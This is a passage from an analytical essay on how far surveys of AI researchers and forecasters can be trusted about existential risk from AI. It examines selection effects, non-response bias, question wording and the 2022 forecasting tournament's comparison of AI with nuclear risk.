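These two groups overlapped heavily and answered within a year of each other, yet one median is three times the other. Bensinger's question should have produced the lower figure, if anything, because it left out deliberate misuse of AI and the other survey included it. One of the people who ran the 2020 survey suggested that MIRI staff explained the difference. They made up 5 of the 27 people who gave Bensinger an affiliation, but only 1 of 43 in 2020. MIRI's respondents had a median of 70%, but removing them, along with everyone who gave no affiliation, only lowers Bensinger's median from 30% to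 26%. The rest of the gap must come from the wording, the answer format, chance, or which members of each organisation replied.

Bensinger had publicly predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Only 11 of the 19 who fitted his description (58%) did. He had talked to these people for years and still overestimated how worried they were, which suggests that the loudest pessimists may also lead outsiders to overestimate how worried the field is.

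The 2026 summit survey covered people its organisers called leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who had already decided that these risks deserve dedicated work.

A critic commenting under the results objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for agreeing with a cluster of ideas, given them essays by central members of that cluster, polled them, and then presented the result as the view of the field's leaders. He guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The organisers replied that attendees' votes had decided which essays were most prominent, and that many people probably answered the poll before reading the essays.

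Another commenter listed groups he thought fell outside the cluster. His list included academic machine learning researchers, who would probably have lowered the median, and MIRI and campaigners for a pause in AI development, who would probably have raised it. A third person, who had attended, thought about half of those groups were decently represented. So the guest list may well have distorted the result, but nobody has shown in which direction.

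These surveys show how much the median can change when a different part of the same field answers. None included separate estimates for nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so they cannot be used to rank AI against those risks.

### Do people become worried by studying the risk?

The main reply to this is that people who study a danger may rate it highly because they understand it. Bensinger made this argument from his own experience. The idea of machines overthrowing humanity still sounded weird to him, and he thought its resemblance to science fiction made it hard to take seriously. But he could judge the arguments with less reliance on that first impression after spending a long time with the idea, working through concrete scenarios, and discussing them with friends. If he is typical, the low estimates of people who have thought about AI only briefly reflect how weird the topic sounds,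 and the field's higher estimates are better.

A few people have described changing their minds in this way. The speaker in *Will AI end everything?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, recalled that on her first visit to America, in 2008, a stranger who was looking after her urged her to drop what she was doing and work on AI risk. She wasn't convinced, but said she would think about it. Stories like hers show that some people didn't fear AI when they arrived, but we hear less from people who thought about the risk and stayed unconvinced, because they don't usually give conference talks about it.

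In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field tried to measure how knowledge of AI safety is related to concern about AI. He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) answered. He asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name.

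People who knew these AI safety ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew about instrumental convergence were also somewhat less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, and that disagreement with its premises may matter less.

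This correlation is weak, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It could be explained equally well by people becoming worried after studying instrumental convergence or by people who were already worried choosing to read about it. A questionnaire given only once can't show which explanation is right.

Another problem is that most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from one Cambridge fellowship, where Field was working. AI safety researchers made up 9.3% of respondents, which is ten people at most. Every average Field reports for them is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven answered the questions about beliefs.

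Even a group that small could produce most of the correlation. Suppose that knowledge and scepticism had no connection at all among safety researchers, and none among everyone else, and that the two groups differed only in their averages. The correlation across the whole sample would then be

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,d_K\,d_S}{s_K\,s_S}$$

where $p$ is the share of safety researchers, $d_K$ and $d_S$ are the gaps between the two groups in knowledge and scepticism, and $s_K$ and $s_S$ are the standard deviations across the sample. Field's figures give $p = 0.093$, $s_S = 1.19$ and a gap in scepticism of about −1.8 points on a five-point scale. He shows that safety researchers knew more about safety concepts, but doesn't state the exact gap. If it was 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3, the formula gives −0.19. The true link among ordinary AI researchers could therefore be close to zero.

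Field's data also complicate the idea that knowledge leads to worry, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning concepts. Even if knowing the safety literature makes worried people experts, the unworried can also claim expertise because they know more about machine learning.

Field tested cause and effect in one part of the study by randomly assigning people to read one of four short passages and asking for their opinions before and after. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Five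 minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for years of study. Participants in the 2022 tournament came closer to real study by debating for months, and few of them changed their minds.

The survey by Carlier and colleagues comes closest to showing how views change after people join the field. In it, 69% of respondents said that, since their first year in the field, they had lowered their estimate of the "Superintelligence" scenario, in which a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. This counts against the idea that the community steadily persuades its members to fear AI more. But the survey asked how likely the scenario was if an AI catastrophe occurred, so many respondents may have just shifted probability to other kinds of AI catastrophe. They also reported their earlier views from memory.

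A third possibility is that people pick up their estimates from those around them. In *aog's Shortform*, the forum user aog called views on advanced AI "suspiciously correlated" and suspected they spread more through social networks and popular writing than through independent reasoning. Sempere noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to rate AI risk higher. He took this as a sign of social pressure, reasoning that isolating people from their normal surroundings makes them more receptive to all sorts of beliefs, true or false. Bensinger agreed that such pressure exists but thought people outside these communities exert stronger pressure in the other direction.

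AI safety experts don't all agree. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 of them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others, and found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected.

### What would settle it

Researchers could separate these explanations by recording people's estimates before they join. AI safety fellowships already collect application forms, and adding a few questions about the probability of various catastrophes would cost almost nothing. The explanations make different predictions:

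| Explanation | Estimate on applying | Change after joining | Effect of studying alone, away from the community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry selection | Already high | Little | Little |
| Study | Ordinary | Rises with time spent on the arguments | Rises |
| Social influence | Ordinary | Rises towards colleagues' estimates | Little |

Anyone running such a project would need to track the people who leave. Suppose 100 newcomers arrive with an estimate of 3%. After two years of study, 50 have raised their estimate to 10% and stay, while the other 50 have lowered theirs to 1% and quit. The average across all 100 has risen to only 5.5%, and half of them have become less worried. But a survey of those who stayed would show that estimates had more than tripled, which would look like strong evidence that study makes people worried.

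Fellowships that get too many good applicants could go further and choose among the borderline cases by lottery. Because chance would decide who joined, comparing winners with losers a few years later would show how joining affects people's risk estimates. The comparison wouldn't separate the effect of studying the arguments from that of social influence, so the researchers would also have to pay some of the losers to study the arguments on their own. The questionnaire should cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, to show whether joining raises the AI estimate more than the others.

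### Pressures towards low numbers

Members of the field also have reasons to understate what they believe. One researcher commented under Bensinger's results that a 2020 survey had made him uneasy, because he was giving 65% to things he expected respected colleagues to put at 10%. He gave his real numbers anyway. But he twice noticed himself unintentionally giving lower probabilities than usual of transformative AI arriving soon when talking to people he thought high numbers would put off.

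Bensinger thought pessimists about AI often keep their estimates private. He argued that people who call a risk unlikely but worth attention sound like sober scientists, while those who call it likely sound like cranks. Very worried people may also keep quiet for fear of causing a panic. If so, public estimates come disproportionately from the field's optimists.

Aird checked the available numbers and wasn't persuaded that people lower their estimates in public. If they did, anonymous surveys should produce higher figures than signed statements. Bensinger's did, but three other anonymous surveys produced notably lower figures than his. Aird also pointed out that people can feel pressure to give high numbers, since the main audience for these estimates is other people who think existential risk is a big deal, and high numbers make them feel vindicated. He expected the pressure to give low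 numbers to be strongest close to academia and government.

The answer format may also have affected the results. Carlier and colleagues asked people to choose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger suggested that the list made low answers look more normal. His own survey asked people to give a number instead.

Employees of AI companies have a more obvious reason to play down the danger, because their pay and shares depend on the technology going ahead. Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society, who argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Company staff are also self-selected, because someone who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to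 help build it, or may quit. A survey of current employees would miss these people.

But a company can also gain from talk of danger, which makes its product sound powerful and might bring regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to comply with. De (2026) describes safety as a strategic discourse, shaped by whoever has the resources to steer public understanding and regulation. A company could therefore play the danger up or down in public, depending on what it wants at the time.

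The few numbers available show no clear commercial effect. OpenAI's respondents in Bensinger's survey had a median of 26%, the same as all respondents with a stated affiliation other than MIRI. But they worked on long-term AI issues and were probably not typical of the company. Among Field's respondents, people in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, scoring 3.57 against 3.27 out of 5. Only about 14 people were from industry, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

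## Do worried AI researchers answer surveys more often?

Surveys of ordinary AI researchers select people for publishing papers rather than for worrying about AI, which avoids one problem with polls of the AI safety field. But most invited researchers never reply, so non-response bias could still make the published estimates too high. The evidence makes a huge distortion unlikely, though no survey has measured what non-respondents think about the risk.

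### How non-response distorts an average

Let $y$ be a researcher's estimate of the risk, and $r$ the probability that this researcher answers the survey. In a large survey, the error in the mean is

$$\bar{y}_{\text{respondents}} - \bar{y}_{\text{population}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, y)}{\bar{r}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average response rate. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(r, y)$, is positive if people with higher estimates are more likely to answer, and zero if answering has no relation to opinion. So a low response rate does no harm by itself, and a survey that only 5% of people answer can be accurate if those 5% are typical. But the same covariance does more damage when few people answer.

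Suppose that out of 1,000 researchers, 200 put the risk at 20% and 800 put it at 2%. The true mean is 5.6%. If 30% of the worried group and 12% of the others answer, the survey gets 60 worried replies and 96 unworried ones, with a mean of about 8.9%. The formula gives the same error of about 3.3 points when we divide the covariance, 0.52 percentage points, by the average response rate, 0.156.

The median in this example is 2% among both the respondents and all 1,000 researchers. But uneven response rates can distort a median too. If 400 of the researchers were worried instead of 200, the survey would get 120 worried replies and 72 unworried ones. The median among respondents would then be 20%, ten times the true one.

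The original survey would produce only 156 replies, and nobody could work out from those how the other 844 people would have answered. The true mean would be about 1.4% (the reported mean multiplied by the response rate) if every non-respondent would have said zero, and about 86% if they would all have said 100%. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires outside evidence about who replies and why.

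### An invitation that gave the subject away

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey that they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked people to assume that machines will one day be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely the long-run effect on humanity was to be "extremely bad", which they explained as an existential catastrophe. Four groups received the questionnaire:

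| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Mean probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |

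The more worried a group was, the higher its response rate, and this raised the overall average. Weighting the four groups by the number of replies gives a mean of 17%, but weighting them by the number of people invited gives 12%. Müller and Bostrom report 18% rather than 17%, probably because some people skipped the question.

Fear of AI needn't have caused this pattern. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the two more worried groups attended, so those people knew who was asking, and most of the others probably didn't. But the error is the same size whatever people's reasons for replying. If the organisers' friends happen to be more worried, a friend who replies as a favour raises the average as much as a campaigner does. The 12% isn't a good estimate for AI researchers in general either, since nearly two-fifths of the people invited to take the survey came from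 those conferences.

The invitation also gave sceptics a reason not to reply, because it said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book, whose subtitle included the word "Dangers". It did ask people to reply even, or especially, if they thought the exercise was misguided, and some sceptics did, with 28 respondents saying the probability of such machines would never reach 90%. But Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused, writing, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

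Müller and Bostrom checked for this problem by following up with people who hadn't replied. They picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond, which three did. The two most-cited authors who replied expected human-level machines earlier than their group's mean and median, while the conference attendee's estimate fell between that group's mean and median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected such machines later, but said the sample was too small for confidence.

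The comparison covered only when people expected human-level machines, so it doesn't show whether worried people were more likely to reply. Someone can expect these machines soon and think they will be harmless. The 25 people who still wouldn't answer are also more of a concern than the three who eventually did, because anyone who objected as strongly as Dreyfus would be among the 25.

### Invitations that hid the subject

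Later researchers tried to keep a survey's topic from affecting who responded. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, to take the survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The invitation offered a financial reward and did not mention the survey's content or goals. They received 352 responses, a rate of 21%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines better than humans at every task would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction.

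The researchers then looked up public information about their respondents and about a random sample of 399 authors who hadn't replied. (The comparison lists 406 respondents, although the paper gives 352 elsewhere.)

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Mean years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Men | 92% | 84% |
| First degree in Asia | 31% | 34% |
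| First degree in North America | 25% | 22% |

Respondents had about 40% fewer citations on average and had spent two and a half fewer years in the field, and both differences are statistically significant. Grace and colleagues called these and the regional differences small, but that is fair only for the regional ones, which chance could explain.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In 2019 they contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences. Of these, 524 (20%) answered, and 296 gave usable forecasts of AI progress. Respondents had a lower h-index, a measure of how much researchers publish and how often their work is cited, and were more likely to work at a university. Zhang and colleagues didn't consider the response bias worrying.

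Junior researchers seem to answer more often, but this probably hasn't changed the risk estimates much. In the 2016 survey, neither seniority nor citations predicted when respondents expected machines to outperform humans. In a later survey, seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes.

The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016 and 2% in 2019. The two surveys drew on the same conferences, had almost the same response rate, and asked nearly the same question. Either opinion in the field moved and later moved back, or such a median can change by a factor of 2.5 when nothing important has changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest change in who responds can move the median from one popular answer to another.

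Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to everyone who had answered in 2016, and 84 of the 352 replied. Unlike in the other surveys, the researchers already had the opinions of the people who didn't reply. The full 2016 group had expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans by 2058. The 49 people whose old and new answers the researchers could match had said 2062 in 2016. This is weak evidence that the people who replied again weren't the ones who had expected advanced AI soonest, since 49 is a small number and all of them had already agreed to one survey. The same comparison, using the 2016 answers about extremely bad outcomes, would test fairly directly whether worried people reply more often.

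### Why similar demographics don't mean similar opinions

Suppose that a fifth of researchers of each sex, region and career stage are worried and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20%, while the rest put it at 2%. If 30% of the worried researchers and 12% of the others answer a survey, respondents will match non-respondents in sex, region and career stage. But the survey will report a mean estimate of 8.9%, when the mean among all researchers is 5.6%.

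The covariance in the formula has two parts. If $d$ stands for a demographic group, and $\bar{r}_d$ and $\bar{y}_d$ for that group's average response rate and average opinion, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r, y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\bar{r}_d, \bar{y}_d) + \mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(r, y \mid d)\right]$$

The first part comes from differences between groups, such as the gap between conference attendees and Greek AI researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The second comes from differences between people in the same group. A demographic check can reveal only the first part.

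For machine learning researchers, the second part is probably the one to worry about, because their demographics barely predict their opinions. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict individual forecasts from characteristics such as sex, career length and region. A few links looked significant, but none would remain so after correcting for the number of comparisons. A sample that matches the field in career length and region could therefore easily be unrepresentative in its opinions.

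### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has repeated the 2016 survey three times. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the results for 2022 and 2023. The 2022 invitation went to a random half of the recent NeurIPS and ICML authors. In 2023 the team added four more publication venues and found email addresses for 20,066 people. These are the figures for an extremely bad long-run outcome, alongside those from the two earlier surveys (the number invited in 2022 follows from the response rate):

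| Year | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 5% | – |
| 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | 2% | – |
| 2022 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 14% |
| 2023 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% |

The 2023 team first tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000 or so. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment should also reduce bias, because it gives people with no interest in the topic a reason to take part.

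A response rate of 15% is normal for this kind of survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. A recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got 4%, according to AI Impacts, and Field's survey of AI researchers got about 10%. But results from a survey with a normal response rate can still be far off. If every non-respondent in 2023 would have said zero, the true mean would be about 1.4% instead of 9%.

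In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If these researchers were 1.4 times as likely to answer as everyone else, they would make up just under half of all the researchers invited, and the true median would be below 5%. They would have to be about four times as likely to answer for their true share to be only a quarter.

A ratio of 1.4 is plausible. Women answered the 2023 survey at about 66% of the overall rate, so response rates can differ this much between groups of researchers for reasons unrelated to fear of AI. The exact figure of 5% could therefore easily be off. A fourfold difference would be much harder to explain, so it is fairly safe to say that at least a sizeable minority of AI researchers think the chance of disaster is 5% or more.

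### Did the topic draw in the worried?

AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers probably answer more often than others. People in that community tend to know about the survey, and a few wrote in to check that colleagues had been invited. But there may be too few of them to change the average much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of these people were safety researchers with an average estimate of 30%, the average for everyone else would be 6.6%, compared with the reported 9% for all respondents.

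AI Impacts also looked at respondents who had given the subject "very little" or "a little" thought, meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Fear of AI is unlikely to be the reason these people spent 15 minutes on a survey.

This is good evidence that committed worriers didn't create the 5% median. It does less to rule out bias from sceptics who didn't respond. Someone who thinks the subject is silly has probably given it very little thought, so the low-thought group could be missing its least worried members.

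Other answers in the 2023 survey strongly suggest that the sample did not consist mainly of alarmed people. Of the respondents, 55% said that concerns about future AI risks come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. About 39% said that faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, slightly more than the 35% who preferred slower progress. And 68% thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. So plenty of unworried researchers responded, although this doesn't show that they were as likely to respond as worried researchers.

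### Did it put off the unworried?

The 2023 invitation described the survey's topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so sceptics couldn't avoid it for being about risk unless they found that out some other way. Some people recognised the organisers anyway. In the 2024 edition, four respondents named Katja Grace in their written comments.

In 2022 Grace varied the logos and affiliations on the survey invitation, using combinations of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, or none at all. Initial response rates were 8–9% across the different logos. She took this as a sign that the organisers' reputation had little effect, though she noted that it wasn't a careful experiment. But if a logo attracted some worried researchers and repelled as many unworried ones, the response rate would stay the same while the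 sample became more worried. Comparing people's answers under each logo would be more informative than comparing response rates.

In 2023, 492 people, or 15% of everyone who opened the survey, looked at the first questions and left. They could see at most three pages without answering anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. On the very pessimistic assumption that all 492 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance, the share giving it 5% or more would fall from 58% to 49%, and the median would fall to just under 5%. These people alone can't account for much of the result.

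People who quit partway through may have skewed the results more in 2022. Almost everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it, but in 2022 only 73% did, and only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question about extremely bad outcomes. If the other 179 had all said zero, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6% instead of 14%. The 2023 mean was 9%, so the missing answers could explain most of the apparent fall in concern. Assuming they would all have said zero is extreme, since they may just have been busy, but the possibility is a reason to trust the 2023 mean more than the 2022 one.

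AI Impacts also included a link in its 2024 invitation for people to explain why they declined, and twelve people used it. Two gave reasons connected with their opinions. One objected to advocacy for slowing AI down, and the other to long-term risks taking attention from systemic problems. AI Impacts suggests such objections might account for around 10% of refusals, but suspects the real share is lower.

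The mean would fall from 9% to 8.2% if 10% of the 2023 non-respondents had stayed away for this reason and would have said zero, and the rest would have answered like the respondents. If the share were two in twelve, the mean would fall to 7.7%. Twelve volunteers can't represent tens of thousands of refusals, and people who say they don't have time may sometimes mean that they don't think the survey is worth their time.

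The 2024 survey may be more vulnerable to non-response than the earlier ones. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents its results, which come from far fewer respondents than the 2,778 of the year before. AI Impacts says the handful of people who explained their refusal were among "tens of thousands". If that means at least 20,000 people were invited, no more than about 8% answered, roughly half the 2023 rate. With a reported mean of 9%, the true mean could then be as low as 0.7% if everyone who didn't answer would have said 0%.

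Grace suggests that future surveys run a better test by paying some people much more than $50. If the extra money brought in many more respondents and their estimates were lower, that would show a bias towards the worried and give some idea of its size. If the estimates stayed the same, the standard results would be much easier to trust.

### Objections to the funding and the questions

Two critics quoted by Scientific American skipped the 2023 survey for different reasons. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought took the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, also didn't take part, but only because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Refusals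 like Dietterich's bias a survey, while refusals like Mitchell's do so only if people who ignore such emails have different views from those who answer.

Mitchell suspected that junior people with less email would be more likely to answer, which fits the 2016 and 2019 comparisons. She also pointed out that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. This is a separate problem from non-response, because even a 100% response rate wouldn't have included researchers who weren't invited. Those who study present-day harms from AI may well have a different view of extinction.

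Dietterich objected in particular to questions that ask people to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task. A researcher who thinks this is impossible cannot say so in the answer and has to estimate what would happen if it were true. This matters when comparing AI with other risks, because someone who sees a 20% chance of such machines, and a 10% chance of disaster if they arrive, would answer 10% even though their estimate of the overall risk is 2%.

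The objection applies to the question on extremely bad outcomes, but not to the survey's three questions about extinction. Those three were worded slightly differently, but in each, respondents directly estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answers in 2023 were 5%, 10% and 5%, so the assumption doesn't appear to have produced the high numbers.

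Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen, and thought such vague scenarios distract from more urgent problems. His answers are in the data, but if other participants came to share his regret and declined later surveys, those surveys will include fewer critics.

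Some researchers also suspect that AI Impacts' funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds influenced how the survey frames existential risk. In response, Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that she has written at length about the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. AI Impacts adds that money for this sort of work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the budget also went to reducing bias by paying respondents, and it would be odd to then distort the results on purpose.

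The results don't follow the funding very closely either. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, another funder linked to effective altruism, also supported the 2019 survey, which produced the lowest median of the four. But Grace's reply deals mainly with deliberate distortion, and funders can also affect what the public hears by choosing which subjects to pay for. Grace thinks it is worth having at least one survey on whether AI researchers believe in existential risk. That is reasonable, but the result is that there are now several large surveys on extinction from AI, none of which includes questions about extinction from other causes.

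### No other risk to compare with

So the surveys can't rank AI against nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The closest thing to a ranking in the 2023 survey covers eleven ways AI could cause trouble. The spread of false information came first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The median of 5% for AI and Ord's figure of 0.1% for nuclear war come from different people, so they don't show that AI is fifty times as dangerous. AI researchers who give their own subject 5% might also give nuclear war 5%, if that is the sort of number they use for any disaster that seems unlikely but possible. Non-response makes the comparison harder still, because a ranking would be distorted less if people who worry about everything are more likely to answer than if people who worry only about AI are. Asking the same respondents one extra question about nuclear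 war would help to tell these cases apart.

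## What happened when AI, nuclear, biology and climate specialists joined one tournament?

Unlike respondents to the AI surveys, participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about both AI and nuclear war. From June to October, the 169 participants estimated the chance of several kinds of disaster by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The superforecasters among them ranked nuclear war as the most likely cause of mass death by 2100, and AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

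According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Hadshar's post on the AI results swaps those numbers, which must be a mistake because its table includes forecasts from 88 superforecasters.

### How the tournament worked

In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped design the tournament, described its four stages. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. The organisers then put superforecasters in some teams and experts from all the fields in others, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, they merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts argued directly. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Participants also had to explain their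 reasoning, and their explanations ran to more than five million words. The organisers paid cash prizes to those whose comments their teammates found most useful.

Rewarding accuracy was harder because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and earned a better score the closer those predictions came. The hope is that predicting what a careful group will conclude requires thinking carefully about the question. But the method rewards knowing the group's opinion even if it is wrong. If the whole group overestimated the risk from AI tenfold, the participant who predicted the group's estimate most accurately would still get the top score.

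People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates for every risk. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Their median was therefore lower than that of superforecasters as a whole.

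These lower numbers aren't necessarily more accurate. Superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' answers. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. People with unusual views may also find it harder to guess what everyone else thinks. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, much as Bensinger had overestimated how worried his colleagues were. Such errors lower a forecaster's reciprocal score, but they don't show that the forecaster is wrong about AI.

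### Who took part

The experts were 32 AI specialists, 15 existential risk generalists, 12 biology specialists, 12 nuclear specialists and 9 climate specialists. The organisers contacted groups working on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. They also posted a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asking interested people to answer initial questions about their views on existential risk. Hundreds of people applied. The organisers offered places to those with the most expertise, and two analysts sorted the experts into fields by their publications and work history.

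This recruitment brought in several professions, but many of the experts had ties to the community that makes the rankings. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. A nuclear specialist who hears about a tournament from an existential risk organisation may well think differently from one who doesn't. The organisers write in their report that they can't claim the people who signed up represent the experts in their fields.

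The 42% covers all five fields together. If most of the meetup attendees were AI specialists, they could raise the experts' figure for AI without changing the nuclear one. If they were spread evenly across the fields, any bias that comes with attending meetups would affect both figures.

Many experts also left early and missed some of the later debate. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The published medians probably still include most of the people who left, since the median for nuclear catastrophe includes forecasts from 73 of the 80 experts.

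### Two rankings from the same people

These are the median estimates for 2100:

| Risk | Group | People | Catastrophe (over 10% dead within five years) | Extinction (under 5,000 left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts | 30 | 12% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 88 | 4% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 13 | 8% | 0.55% |
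| Nuclear weapons | Existential risk generalists | 15 | 7.24% | 0.7% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts from other fields | 45 | 8% | 0.19% |

(In three of the expert groups, one person fewer answered the extinction question. The table has 13 nuclear experts although the organisers' list has 12.)

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. They rated other risks lower on both measures. They gave pathogens, which the organisers asked about in a separate survey afterwards, a 1.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.012% chance of causing extinction. For natural hazards such as asteroids, the figures were 0.05% and 0.0043%.

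The order changes because the superforecasters expected far more people to survive a nuclear catastrophe than an AI one. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests they thought roughly 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. Some participants pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, leaving people alive on Pacific islands and in the Arctic. Others made a similar argument about AI, saying that an AI system would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing people in remote places. But a hostile AI could search for survivors, unlike fallout or cold.

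The ranking also depends on the forecast date. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by 2030 at 0.001% from nuclear weapons and 0.0001% from AI, and nuclear weapons ranked first on both measures for that date. AI overtook them only in the extinction forecasts for 2050 and 2100. Its first place therefore depends on what forecasters in 2022 expected from systems that nobody had built yet.

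The superforecasters, most of whom have no connection to effective altruism, also ranked AI first, but by a much smaller margin than Ord does. They rated it about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, while Ord rates it 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Some of that difference may arise because Ord counts outcomes other than extinction, and AI seems more likely than nuclear war to leave survivors permanently without control of their future. The superforecasters also rated nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, while Ord rates engineered pandemics more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. The two sets of estimates have roughly similar ratios for nuclear war and natural hazards, but not for AI or engineered pathogens, so Hadshar's claim that the superforecasters agree with Ord on the ratios between the risks,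 if not on their absolute size, is only partly right.

When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters gave nuclear risk the most only when a survey after the tournament asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks. They may have thought that nuclear risk deserved more money in total but that AI was more neglected.

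### Whose pessimism changes the order?

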